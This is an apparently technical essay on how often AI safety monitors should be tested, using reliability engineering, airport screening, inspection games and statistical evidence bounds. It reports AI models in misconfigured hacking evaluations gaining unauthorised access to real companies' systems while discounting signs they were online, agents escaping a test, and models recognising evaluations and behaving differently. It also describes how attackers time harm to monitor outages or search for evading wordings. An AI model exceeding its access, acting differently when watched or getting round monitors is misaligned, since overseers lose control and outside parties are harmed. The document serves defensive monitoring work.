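The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers took far longer to find. It began at launch, when the company first released models with those safeguards. Sending one harmful test request on each platform that day would have exposed it, but only if someone had listed every platform. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, written while the gap was still open. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

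Another safeguard failed on the same platforms when a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nearly all of the exposure occurred before detection, and testing can shorten that period.

### New work for an old monitor

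A monitor's miss rate can rise even when the monitor hasn't changed. Yang's rule layer usually missed 6% of harmful actions, but it missed 53% in cloud and supply-chain work. If an agent took on that work and a fifth of its harmful actions occurred there, the overall miss rate would rise to about 15%, while a test made up of the old cases would still show 6%.

The developers' extra pack of cloud rules caught 17 of the 46 actions that the rule layer had missed in this area. Even with the pack installed, the rules still missed a third of the area's harmful actions, so an operator who assumed the pack had closed the gap would have been wrong.

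Giving an agent a new tool, new permissions or a new group of users should trigger a test that includes new cases matching the new work. What users ask for can also shift gradually, with no specific date to trigger a test. An operator could look for such shifts by comparing the commands in recent traffic with those in the test set every month.

### One misconfiguration across several exercises

Isolation from the internet is also a safety check, and it can be broken from the start. In 2026 Anthropic tested its models' hacking ability in environments built by an outside company, Irregular. The models ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Safety therefore depended on the environments being isolated from the internet, and the models were told that they had no internet access.

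The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither company knew this until Anthropic began to review its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped from a test. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems.

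The first review relied on an AI agent to search 141,006 runs, and it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. The fault had gone unnoticed for about six months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other incidents as severe.

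All four exercises came from the same partner, and the check failed in each because of the same mistaken belief about isolation. The incidents happened in seven runs, but they were not seven independent failures of isolation. Anthropic also faults the models, which tended to discount evidence that they were on the real internet.

That bias could have made a backup monitor fail too. When Anthropic later tested its monitors on the records of the first three incidents, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a new offline monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed one incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

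According to Anthropic, carefully checking every internet path before the exercises began and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The simplest such check is a small program inside the environment that tries to reach an outside address. If the program connects, the exercise does not start. The check takes seconds and works even if either company is wrong about the settings.

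Anthropic had relied largely on the environment's configuration, and staff generally ran automated reviews of only a sample of records afterwards. It now asks partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model look for ways out under close human supervision. A monthly test of one environment would have been a poor substitute for these checks, because each new environment can introduce its own mistake.

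### Attackers who look for the weak moment

Attackers break the assumption that harmful actions come at times unrelated to the monitor's failures. They try repeatedly, notice when something gets through, and do it again.

Suppose a monitor is down 2.1% of the time, as in the running example with monthly tests. An attacker sends one harmful request a day as a probe, and 50 a day whenever the monitor is down. Over an average year, the monitor is down for 7.6 days, so about 380 requests arrive during failures and 357 at other times. Even if the monitor catches everything while it works, 52% of the harmful requests get through. In general, if attackers are k times as active during failures, and U is the unavailability, the share is

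kU/(1 − U + kU).

Weekly tests would reduce the danger from 52% to 19%, so frequent testing is still valuable. But the average of 0.48% with weekly tests would understate the remaining danger by a factor of forty.

Attackers can search for weaknesses in a working monitor. If a monitor misses 11% of harmful requests and attempts are independent, someone who tries ten different wordings has a 69% chance of finding at least one that works. After that, the relevant miss rate is the one for that wording, which may be close to 100%. The attacker can also share the wording with others.

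Yang warns that the measured overlaps between rules and judges do not apply when an attacker knows the rules. Such an attacker can write an action that matches none of the rules and word it to mislead the judges.

The AI agent can also do the searching. Anthropic notes that hacking exercises reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. It asks partners to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible. A badly configured exercise can therefore weaken the isolation and also make the agent more likely to look for a way through it.

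### Measuring the attacker's search

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial answer. It describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from misuse of an AI assistant below a chosen threshold. The argument starts from how much effort an attacker needs, rather than treating harmful requests as random.

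The developer recruits a *red team*, people with an incentive to get past the safeguards, and gives them a set of harmful requests. For each member, the developer records how many requests the assistant has fulfilled against the hours the member has spent. Banning members' accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer instead tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures, to their hours.

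A model then calculates risk by combining the red team's results with estimates of how long a novice would need to cause large-scale harm and how long novices are willing to try. Safeguards lower the estimated risk by making an attempt take longer, so more people would give up.

Testing continues after release, because the pool of attackers grows. The red team keeps searching, with help from social media and black markets, and the developer pays for reports of new methods and updates the classifiers every 24 hours. The developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk crosses the threshold. This part of the argument depends on three claims:

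- The developer can bring the risk down within a month of seeing it rise towards the threshold.
- The tests give a cautious estimate of the risk one month ahead.
- That estimate is currently below the threshold.

Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary stand-in for however long a developer really needs.

The time between evaluations plus the time to respond must therefore be shorter than the time the risk would take to reach the threshold. If the estimated risk is 40% of the threshold and could double every month, it could reach the threshold in about 40 days. A developer who needs 30 days to respond would have to notice the rise within about ten days, no matter how low the average failure rate has been.

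Risk may also jump without a rising trend for the developer to observe, for example if someone posts a method that defeats every safeguard. Clymer and colleagues therefore add a claim that the model can be used to bound the harm that would emerge over the following month or more if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. That bound depends on how much harm people could do in that time, which is hard to estimate for something that has never happened.

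The argument also assumes that the safeguards stay in place throughout, but on Anthropic's contractor platforms they did not. Continued red-teaming can find new ways past a working safeguard, but the developer still needs simple, frequent tests on every route to confirm that the safeguard is running. The example covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it gives no estimate for skilled attackers or for AI agents that act harmfully themselves.

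### Unpredictable test times

A fixed schedule has another weakness if an attacker can learn it. Suppose an employee can switch a monitor off and needs seven days to do something harmful. If tests run every 30 days, the employee can switch the monitor off just after one test and back on before the next, so every test happens while the monitor is on.

Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. An inspector can make only a limited number of inspections, and an opponent will break the rules if the chance of detection is low enough. Early versions were about arms-control treaties. The inspector usually does best to inspect at random, because an opponent can plan around any pattern.

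The operator could decide at random each day whether to test the monitor, with a one-in-30 chance of a test. The average number of tests stays the same, but a seven-day attack now has a 21% chance of detection whenever it starts. A fixed schedule with a secret starting day would do slightly better, at 23%, but only until the attacker learned the date of one test and could work out the rest. With random daily testing, knowing the dates of past tests doesn't help the attacker predict the next one.

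Whether 21% is enough depends on what the attacker stands to lose. If success brings a gain G, detection brings a loss L, and q is the chance of detection, then the attack is worthwhile only if (1 − q)G is greater than qL. It stops being worthwhile once q exceeds

G/(G + L).

An employee who would lose nine times as much as they could gain is deterred by a 10% chance of detection, which requires one test every 67 days on average. If the loss only equals the gain, the chance must exceed 50%, which requires a test about every 11 days. These intervals do not depend on the monitor's failure rate. Testing does not deter someone with a disposable account, who loses almost nothing when a test exposes the attack, so it can only limit how long the weakness lasts.

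Random timing delays the detection of accidental failures, because the next test comes an average of 30 days after a failure, instead of 15 days with a regular schedule. In the running example, this doubles unavailability from 2.1% to about 4.2%. Testing on one random day in each calendar month raises it only to 2.4%, but an attacker who notices a test on the 3rd then knows that there won't be another until the next month.

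An operator who worries about both accidents and attackers can add tests at random times to the regular tests and the tests after changes. If an automated test costs a few cents, several random tests a day would keep both the wait and the attacker's safe period short. These tests won't catch an attacker who can recognise a test as it arrives and switch the monitor back on for it.

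## What different tests can detect

Even well-timed tests limit only the failures they can detect. A test that takes almost no effort may show only that a program is running, while finding a shared blind spot can take skilled people weeks.

### A signal that the monitor is running

In the test that uses the fewest resources, the monitor's software sends a signal every few seconds, and an alarm sounds if the signal stops. This detects outages in which the software has crashed or lost its connection, but not degradations or blind spots, because the software keeps running during those.

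Checking that a monitor's overall signal looks normal can miss a partial outage. When Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off on its contractor platforms, they were still running elsewhere, so their overall signal would have looked normal. A better test is to compare the number of commands an agent ran with the number of verdicts the monitor returned, as long as one wrong setting cannot switch off both counts.

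US nuclear guidance warns against relying on weak tests of this kind. *Technical Specification Surveillance Interval Extension Using Self-Diagnostics* (Muhlheim, Coles and colleagues, 2023) quotes a rule that a test can reveal a failure only if the failure would change the test's result. Checking the wiring of a relay's coil, for example, does not show that the relay will move. The paper also describes a reactor protection system with a "watchdog timer", which signals for a shutdown unless the processor keeps resetting it. An AI operator could similarly block an agent's commands whenever the monitor's signal stops, so that people notice a monitor crash because the agent's work halts.

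### Replaying known harmful cases

An operator can also send the monitor stored cases with known answers, as Yang did with 560 harmful actions. Replaying these cases detects degradations and any blind spots that someone has found and added to the set. If each verdict costs a cent, a run of 500 cases costs five dollars, so most of the expense is in writing and labelling the cases.

The test set needs harmless cases too, or a monitor that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Faults in the test software can inflate the score just as much. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a broken safety test usually shows no successful attacks, so nobody has a reason to look for the fault.

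Replay usually runs outside the live system, so it misses mistakes in how traffic reaches the monitor. It may also give the monitor information that it lacks in live use. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that the usefulness of a language-model judge depended more on how developers connected it to the task than on which judge they chose. In one exploratory experiment, showing the judge the user's request without the accompanying constraints hurt the results nearly as much as hiding the task entirely. If the replayed cases include a company's rules but the live software omits them, the replay will overstate what the monitor catches.

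### Planting harmful cases in live traffic

A planted case takes the same route as a real command, so it can reveal an outage caused by a wrong setting on that route. A series of planted cases can also reveal a large degradation. Sending one takes little effort, but engineers must first make sure that it does no damage if the monitor lets it through. The operator needs planted cases on every route, and they will not reveal a blind spot unless someone has thought of that kind of case.

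Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compares the results with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags.

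Screeners who found more of the planted images also tended to find more of the real items. But the planted images were easier: screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the planted images, reaching about 90% in the later years. In an earlier study at an international airport, screeners thought about a third of such images looked unrealistic. Screeners may also have learned to recognize the images, since the airport's own minimum required it to replace only about a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate this familiarity from real improvement.

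For AI monitors, this suggests using planted cases to track changes over time or compare reviewers, but not to estimate the miss rate on real harm. Buser and colleagues also warn against dropping covert tests. Planted images test only how well screeners read X-rays, and a screener who learns that a bag contains no planted image may wrongly assume the bag is safe.

Airports also plant cases to keep screeners alert. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, so the software puts a threat in about 3% of bags. People who review an agent's commands might benefit in the same way. A classifier does not become less alert when threats are rare, so planted cases only measure its performance.

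### Drills that include people

An end-to-end drill starts with an agent doing something that looks harmful and ends when someone stops it. It can reveal that alerts go to an unread inbox, that the person on call lacks permission to pause the agent, or that responders make the wrong decision. In June 2026, OpenAI's detector raised an alert, but staff let the run continue. The detector would have passed all the simpler tests. A drill could also show whether responders meet OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a severe alert.

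Drills take hours of staff time and may interrupt real work, so an operator might run only a few a year. Each drill covers one scenario and provides little information about the miss rate or blind spots. Telling responders in advance would spoil the result, although someone must know enough to prevent an accident.

The airport's quality-control team rated the difficulty of each covert test, then checked the rating against the recorded X-ray image. An AI operator could do the same with the alerts in its drills, because missing an obvious alert is more worrying than missing a subtle one.

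### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers look for kinds of harm missing from the test set, so they are the best of these options for finding blind spots that the checks share. They are also the most expensive, because the work takes experts days or weeks. They should attack all the checks together, because results for individual checks poorly predict how the whole set performs.

A red team that attacks a company's main product will not notice an outage on a platform it never uses. If the team finds nothing, the monitor may be good or the team may have run out of time or ideas. When it finds a successful attack, the operator can add several variants to the replay set. Retesting an attack that took a week to find then costs a few cents, and the variants make it harder for developers to pass by fixing only the original wording.

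### Combining partial and full tests

The *coverage* of a test, c, is the fraction of possible hidden failures that it would reveal. Suppose an operator runs a partial test at intervals of T₁ and a full test, which reveals every failure, at longer intervals of T₂. Failures that the partial test can detect occur at a rate of cλ and last T₁/2 on average. The others occur at a rate of (1 − c)λ and last T₂/2. The monitor's unavailability is therefore

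cλT₁/2 + (1 − c)λT₂/2.

With λ = 0.5 failures a year, a daily partial test with 90% coverage, and a yearly full test, the first term is 0.06% and the second is 2.5%. The monitor is down about 2.6% of the time, almost entirely because of failures that the daily test cannot detect. Running the partial test every hour would only reduce the total to 2.5%.

The table gives the unavailability with daily partial tests. The coverage values are the lower limits of the low, medium and high classes in the IEC 61508 standard.

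| Coverage of the daily test | Full test every year | Full test every three months | Full test every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 0.87% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 0.69% | 0.27% |
| 99% | 0.32% | 0.13% | 0.09% |

A test's coverage must account for how often each type of failure happens. A test that detects nine of ten known types of failure has less than 90% coverage if the tenth is the most common.

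Plant engineers use the same idea for emergency shutdown valves, which they cannot close completely without stopping production. In *partial stroke testing*, they move the valve part of the way to show that it is not stuck. They still have to close it completely from time to time to check that it will close fully.

Low coverage is especially harmful when the failures a test misses are the ones the monitors share. Suppose 10% of each of two monitors' failures are shared (β = 0.1), and the daily test has 90% coverage. If the test misses the same proportion of shared and separate failures, both monitors are down together about 0.3% of the time. If it misses exactly the shared failures, both are down 2.5% of the time, and the second monitor adds almost no protection against outages. This could happen if a wrong setting sends real traffic past both monitors while test traffic still reaches them.

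The formula leaves out blind spots, which belong in the miss rate and which even a "full" test may not find.

### Self-diagnostics in nuclear plants

Many digital safety systems run partial tests on themselves all the time. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's report on using these self-diagnostics to justify longer intervals between manual tests, Muhlheim and colleagues describe three approaches, which a plant would try in order:

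- Calculate the added risk of a longer interval without giving the self-diagnostics any credit. If the risk is acceptable, use them only to check that the equipment stays reliable afterwards.
- If the risk is too high, recalculate it on the basis that staff can promptly repair the failures that the self-diagnostics detect. The calculation must still include undetectable failures, faults in the self-diagnostics and mistakes during repairs.
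- If the risk is still too high, divide the test procedure into parts and try to lengthen the interval for only some of them.

They examined data from a digital system at an operating plant, where the proposal was to extend the test interval from 184 days to 18 months. The plant estimated that this would increase the risk of core damage by less than about one in 100 million a year, so the first approach was enough. Self-diagnostics or attentive operators had detected more than 90% of recorded failures. Ten records appeared to show instruments drifting out of adjustment, but seven concerned a device used for testing, and the self-diagnostics had caught the other three.

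The study could not try out the second approach, which would give self-diagnostics real credit, because the system contributed so little to the plant's overall risk. The 90% figure does not measure coverage, because failures that nobody found would not be in the records. Muhlheim and colleagues could not work out the coverage from the system's design either, because the details were confidential.

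Assessors sometimes estimate coverage by deliberately inserting faults, though these may differ from the faults that occur in service. This would be fairly easy for an AI monitor. In a copy of the system, engineers could disconnect the monitor from one route, swap in an older model or delete part of its instructions, then see whether the daily test fails. If the test detects 18 of 20 such faults, 90% is a reasonable first estimate of its coverage, but only for the kinds of fault the engineers thought of. The exercise also checks the test itself. Muhlheim and colleagues say plants that rely on self-diagnostics instead of manual tests may need to check those diagnostics periodically.

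### When one model family writes, monitors and grades

A company might use one family of models to write its test cases, run its monitor and grade the results. If those models do not recognise some kind of harm, it may be missing from both the tests and the monitor's alerts, and the monitor will score well. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) makes a similar argument about software security, where models increasingly write, defend and test programs. Researchers have measured shared errors between pairs of roles, but Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has measured them across all three.

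Ghanem proposes taking a checker's miss rate on flaws produced by a particular model and dividing it by the checker's miss rate on flaws from an independent source. If a monitor misses 12% of harmful actions by agents from its own model family and 6% of those by agents from other families, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 would suggest independence. The comparison is fair only if both groups of actions are equally hard to recognise, which is difficult to establish.

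*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) shows how much a judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the test cases. In the main test, judges had to recognise flawed answers written by GPT-4o. For 200 of the questions, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers and kept everything else the same. Every judge did worse, by an average of 17.8 percentage points and by as much as 40 on one kind of error. GPT-4o had rated the two sets of flaws as about equally subtle, so its ratings did not predict the drop. The ranking of the judges changed little, which suggests that test cases from a single writer are better for comparing monitors than for estimating how much harm each will miss.

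The evidence that AI judges favour responses from their own model or family is mixed. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), most of the judges tested on such responses favoured them more than human raters and unrelated judges did. *CSWBench* (2026) found a similar preference in creative writing, although removing the related judges did not change the ranking of the models. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found no meaningful preference among three models grading short answers. The bias may be weaker when an answer is clearly right or wrong. In most tests of a monitor, the operator can avoid it by labelling each case "allow" or "block" in advance and grading with ordinary software.

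Writing independent cases is harder. Models from other companies help, but Ghanem notes that they are trained on much of the same public text. Rule-based programs do not share a model's tendencies, but they detect only the faults their developers planned for. People can add cases that no model suggested, and they grade more independently if they decide before seeing the model's answer.

Changing graders will not fix an unclear policy. If a company has not decided whether "clean up the PR" permits an agent to overwrite shared code history, several independent graders could all accept the monitor's mistake. Someone responsible for the policy has to decide what the instruction permits.

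### Test sets that the monitor has learned

A fixed test set becomes less informative as developers adjust the monitor to pass it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten models that classify prompts as safe or harmful. The model with the best overall score was right on 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. Another model's accuracy fell by 6.5 points. Many of the new prompts disguised harmful requests as business or research, so they may have been harder as well as unfamiliar.

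*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. A detector that scored perfectly on a benchmark that overlapped with public data scored zero on 200 JailbreakBench examples, which the researchers considered new to it. JailbreakBench was one of Young's public collections, so a case that is new to one monitor may be familiar to another.

Training a monitor to detect one kind of harm can make it worse at recognising another. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to detect unsafe code. Its miss rate on that task fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on code that exploited loopholes in its instructions rose from 49% to 86%. An operator who replayed only the unsafe code would have found no misses and would not have detected the decline. Training on all the available kinds of misbehaviour still left a miss rate of 70% on the loophole cases.

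As a precaution, the operator can divide new test cases at random into two groups and show the developers only one. If the monitor later does much better on the cases the developers have seen, it is probably overfitted to those cases. The operator can then replace some of the old cases with new ones.

### Tests that the system recognises

Even a new case can look like a test. A human reviewer who notices this may take more care than usual, an agent may behave better, and a language-model monitor could become stricter or more lenient. The offline monitor that Anthropic tried on its hacking incidents would have missed one of them because it classified the environment as a simulation.

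*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could tell if records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. Among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

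Asking models whether they are being tested measures whether they can recognize a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted or act differently as a result. A model may also notice without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to mention that it might be in a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing such remarks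 had at most small effects on their answers. This uncertainty alone can make a test less useful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Most of this research studies models whose own conduct is being tested, so it may not apply to monitors. An operator can check a monitor by giving it a mix of planted and real sessions and asking which are planted. If the monitor answers honestly and cannot tell, it probably won't recognise tests in normal operation either. If it can tell, its test score may not reflect how well it performs on real traffic.

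Making planted cases realistic can conflict with making them independent. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a session affected how real it looked, and that replacing up to nine of the latest messages did not remove the effect. Cases from an outside model may therefore stand out among the live agent's sessions. An operator could use the agent's own model to write the ordinary work around a harmful action that independent people chose.

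## How much evidence an interval needs

The formulas for a test interval need five inputs, which the operator has to estimate:

- the failure rate, λ, from records of when the monitor stopped working
- the fraction of failures that also disable the backup, β, from the same records
- the joint miss rate, from running all the monitors on the same harmful cases
- the coverage of each test, from inserting faults on purpose
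- the repair time, from past repairs or drills

Coverage and repair time are the quickest to estimate because engineers can insert a fault or stage a repair at any time. The joint miss rate takes longer because people have to write and label the cases. λ and β take the longest because they depend on failures that occur only while monitors are in service, so faster computers don't speed up data collection.

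### The rule of three

If a monitor has hidden failures at a rate λ, the chance that it runs for a time E without one is e^(−λE). At a rate of 1/E that chance is 37%, so a clean record would not be surprising, but at 3/E it is only 5%. After a clean record, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/E, and call this the *rule of three*. As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, this kind of confidence means that software worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test, not that the software has a 95% chance of being better than the bound.

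Twelve clean monthly tests of one monitor cover one year, so they show only that λ is below about 3 a year. If λ were 3, a monitor tested monthly would be down about 12% of the time, compared with 2.1% in the running example. At that rate, two independent checks would need to be tested weekly instead of every 40 days to stay within the 0.1% limit. Showing that λ is below the example's 0.5 a year takes about six monitor-years without a failure.

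Testing daily would not speed this up. A year of daily passes covers only one year of service, and a single pass at the end of that year would support the same bound, as long as no failure had cleared up by itself.

Even a good monitor can fail during the six years needed to show a rate below 0.5 a year. The chance of no failures in that time is about 74% if the true rate is 0.05 a year, and only 5% if it is exactly 0.5. After one failure, the bound rises from 3/E to about 4.7/E, so the operator needs about nine and a half monitor-years in total to show a rate below 0.5.

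If updates cause most of the failures, the operator can measure evidence in updates as well as in years. In the earlier example, there were 12 updates a year, and each had about a 3% chance of breaking the monitor. To show that the chance is no higher, the operator needs about 96 updates without a failure, which takes eight years. Counting updates doesn't give a faster answer, but it lets a team that plans to update twice as often see that failures caused by updates will probably double.

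#### Pooling records

An operator with six monitors could collect six monitor-years of data in one calendar year, but pooling the data assumes that the monitors have the same failure rate. If five of them fail 0.1 times a year and the sixth fails 2.5 times, the average is 0.5, and a test interval based on that average would be much too long for the sixth.

Pooling also assumes that the monitors fail independently. If all six read the same settings file, a year without trouble from that file is one year of evidence about it, not six.

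Nuclear engineers accept similar assumptions because they have so few failures to study. Cofre-Martel, Rochon and colleagues (2022), in *A Bayesian Method for Estimating Potential Impact of Increase in STI*, combined records of steam-driven pumps from three plants. Inspections at each plant had found only one failure to start in more than 20 years. The calculation assumes all the pumps have the same failure rate, but three failures provide little evidence for or against that assumption.

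### What assuming independence saves

The same rule applies to test cases. If a set of monitors has no joint miss in n harmful cases, its joint miss rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Direct evidence for a rate below one in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 relevant cases with no joint miss. If each case takes five minutes to write and label, that is 250 hours.

Multiplying separate miss rates looks much cheaper. If two monitors are independent, each needs a miss rate of only about 3.2%, because 0.032² is about 0.001. Showing this takes about 95 clean cases for each monitor, and both can use the same 95. (Each bound has its own chance of being wrong, so an operator who wants 95% confidence in both together needs about 115.)

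The independence assumption therefore replaces roughly 2,900 cases of evidence. Without it, the 95 cases show only that the joint miss rate is below about 3%, since two monitors cannot both miss a case more often than either one misses it. If each monitor misses 3.2% of cases and their misses are only slightly correlated (φ = 0.1), both miss about 0.4% of cases. That is four times the target, and 95 cases would probably not reveal it.

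Real monitors seldom have clean records. In Yang's experiments, 7 of 560 harmful actions (1.3%) got past both the rule layer and the Opus judge, but the 95% range for the true rate is about 0.5% to 2.6%. The collection that the developers had used to tune the rules has 129 harmful actions, and none of them got past both the rule layer and the judge in any pairing. Yang therefore gives only a lower bound on how many independent layers those pairs are worth. By the rule of three, a pair could still miss up to 2.3% of such actions.

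An interval should be based on the number of cases, not the number of verdicts. Ten monitors that judge 100 cases produce 1,000 verdicts, but the verdicts on one case tend to be right or wrong together. Hossain and colleagues found that treating every verdict of their ten judges as separate evidence understated the variance of the average vote by a factor of 2.85. In up to 28% of their comparisons, this made one system look significantly better than another when an analysis by case found no significant difference. Rewording attacks creates a similar problem, because 3,000 reworded versions of 30 attacks may provide little more evidence than the 30 originals.

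Small samples also make estimates of coverage imprecise. If a daily test detects 18 of 20 inserted faults, the 95% range for its coverage is 68% to 99%. In the earlier example with a full test once a year, this means the monitor could be down from 0.4% to 8% of the time.

### How little a few shared failures show

The shared fraction, β, is harder to estimate than λ because only some of the failures are shared. Suppose one of two checks has failed ten times, and one of those failures also disabled the other check. The best estimate of β is 10%, but the 95% range is about 0.3% to 45%.

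In the running example, with the 0.1% limit, a β of 0.3% allows 39 days between tests and a β of 45% allows only 3.3 days. These intervals span almost the whole range from independent checks to checks that always fail together. At 0.5 failures a year, the ten failures would have taken about 20 years to collect. Including the second check's nine separate failures narrows the range for β only slightly, to between 0.3% and 41%.

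Ten failures of one check, none of them shared, show only that β is below 26%, which allows tests every five and a half days. The table gives the evidence needed for several claims at 95% confidence, assuming every result is favourable.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| λ is below 3 a year | 1 monitor-year with no failures |
| λ is below 0.5 a year | 6 monitor-years with no failures |
| Joint miss rate is below 1% | 300 harmful cases with no joint miss |
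| Joint miss rate is below 0.1% | 3,000 harmful cases with no joint miss |
| Test coverage is above 90% | 29 inserted faults, all detected |
| β is below 10% | 29 failures of one check, none shared with its backup |
| β is below 1% | 299 failures of one check, none shared with its backup |

At the example's failure rate, the pair would take 58 years to produce 29 failures and about 600 years to produce 299. Operators of a new AI monitor cannot wait that long, so their own failure records will not justify a low β. That justification has to come mostly from how the checks are built and maintained, and until it exists, an interval near the short end of the range is safer.

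### Failing to find a correlation

An operator who finds no correlation between two monitors' misses may have too few cases to detect one. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of 300 harmful cases, and three of those cases get past both. If the misses were independent, the expected number of joint misses would also be three, so the estimated φ is zero. But three joint misses are also consistent with a true joint miss rate of up to 2.9%, nearly three times the estimated 1%, and with a φ of about 0.2.

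To show that the monitors are independent, the operator first decides how large a correlation would be tolerable, then collects enough cases to rule out anything larger. In this example, the operator might accept a joint miss rate of up to 1.5%. If the monitors are independent, the operator would need about 3,200 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below that limit, compared with the 560 in Yang's experiments.

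Butler and Finelli give a more extreme example in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, so if they are independent, they should fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. Engineers who ran them for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure and be tempted to conclude that the programs are independent.

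### Learning faster

An operator can use three methods to get more from limited evidence. The first updates an estimate as results come in, the second lets testers stop early without misleading themselves, and the third uses data on other people's failures.

#### Updating after a longer interval

*Bayesian updating* starts with a belief about a quantity and adjusts it as evidence arrives. Suppose the operator's starting belief about λ carries as much weight as having seen one failure in two years. The estimate is then 0.5 a year, and after k failures in a further E years it becomes

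(1 + k)/(2 + E).

A year without failures lowers the estimate to 0.33, and a year with one failure raises it to 0.67. If the starting belief had been as strong as evidence of ten failures in 20 years, a year without failures would have lowered the estimate only to 0.48. The method therefore responds quickly to new evidence only when the starting belief is weak, and a single failure can then change the estimate a lot.

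Updating is especially useful after an operator lengthens a test interval, because the failure rate may change too. Staff who test a pump sometimes notice wear and fix it before the pump fails, so fewer tests could mean more failures. If the failure rate λ rises in proportion to the interval, doubling the interval quadruples the unavailability of a single check instead of doubling it. For two independent checks, the time when both are down rises sixteenfold instead of fourfold.

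In the American plant documents that Cofre-Martel and colleagues reviewed, analysts assume this proportional rise when they propose a longer interval. Plants must reassess the assumption later, but they may wait years for enough failures to do so. Cofre-Martel and colleagues suggest using old test records to judge how each test would have ended if the interval had been longer. Their example has six records. Three were failures, and each still counts as one. In another, the pump worked but vibrated more than usual, and they give it a 70% chance of failing with a longer interval. The remaining two pumps worked at low flow and get 50% each. The expected total is 4.7 failures instead of three, and the updated estimate uses that figure.

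They assumed the wear in the three successful tests to illustrate the method, so the 4.7 is not a finding about pumps. With these inputs, the estimated failure rate rose almost in proportion to the interval, mainly because there were fewer inspections. They conclude that the simple proportional assumption might be a practical approximation that avoids having to judge every record.

An AI operator could review near misses in the same way. If staff found a full disk during a monthly test and cleared it before the monitor stopped, they could estimate the chance that it would have caused an outage had tests been three months apart. Without physical wear, there is less reason to expect that chance to rise in proportion to the interval. The estimates would also be guesses at first, and Cofre-Martel and colleagues say plants still need guidelines to make such judgements consistent.

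#### Checking results as they arrive

Testers often check results after each case and stop when they have seen enough, which invalidates ordinary statistical tests. A test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time is certain to give one eventually if someone keeps checking after each new case and stops at the first alarm.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by treating an audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with $1 of imaginary money and bets that the system is worse than required on some kind of case. If the system meets the requirement, the odds give the auditor no expected profit, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however the auditor chooses cases and whenever they stop. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence of a weakness.

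Suppose a monitor must catch at least 95% of every common kind of harmful action, and the auditor bets that it catches only 80% of password leaks. Each miss multiplies the auditor's money by 0.20/0.05, or 4, and each catch multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If the monitor misses three of the first nine leaks, the auditor has about $23 and can stop.

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues audited a language-model system that extracts information about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. An automated auditor that was not given the categories learned to choose more cases from those with low agreement. Across the experiments, this auditing method sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 cases.

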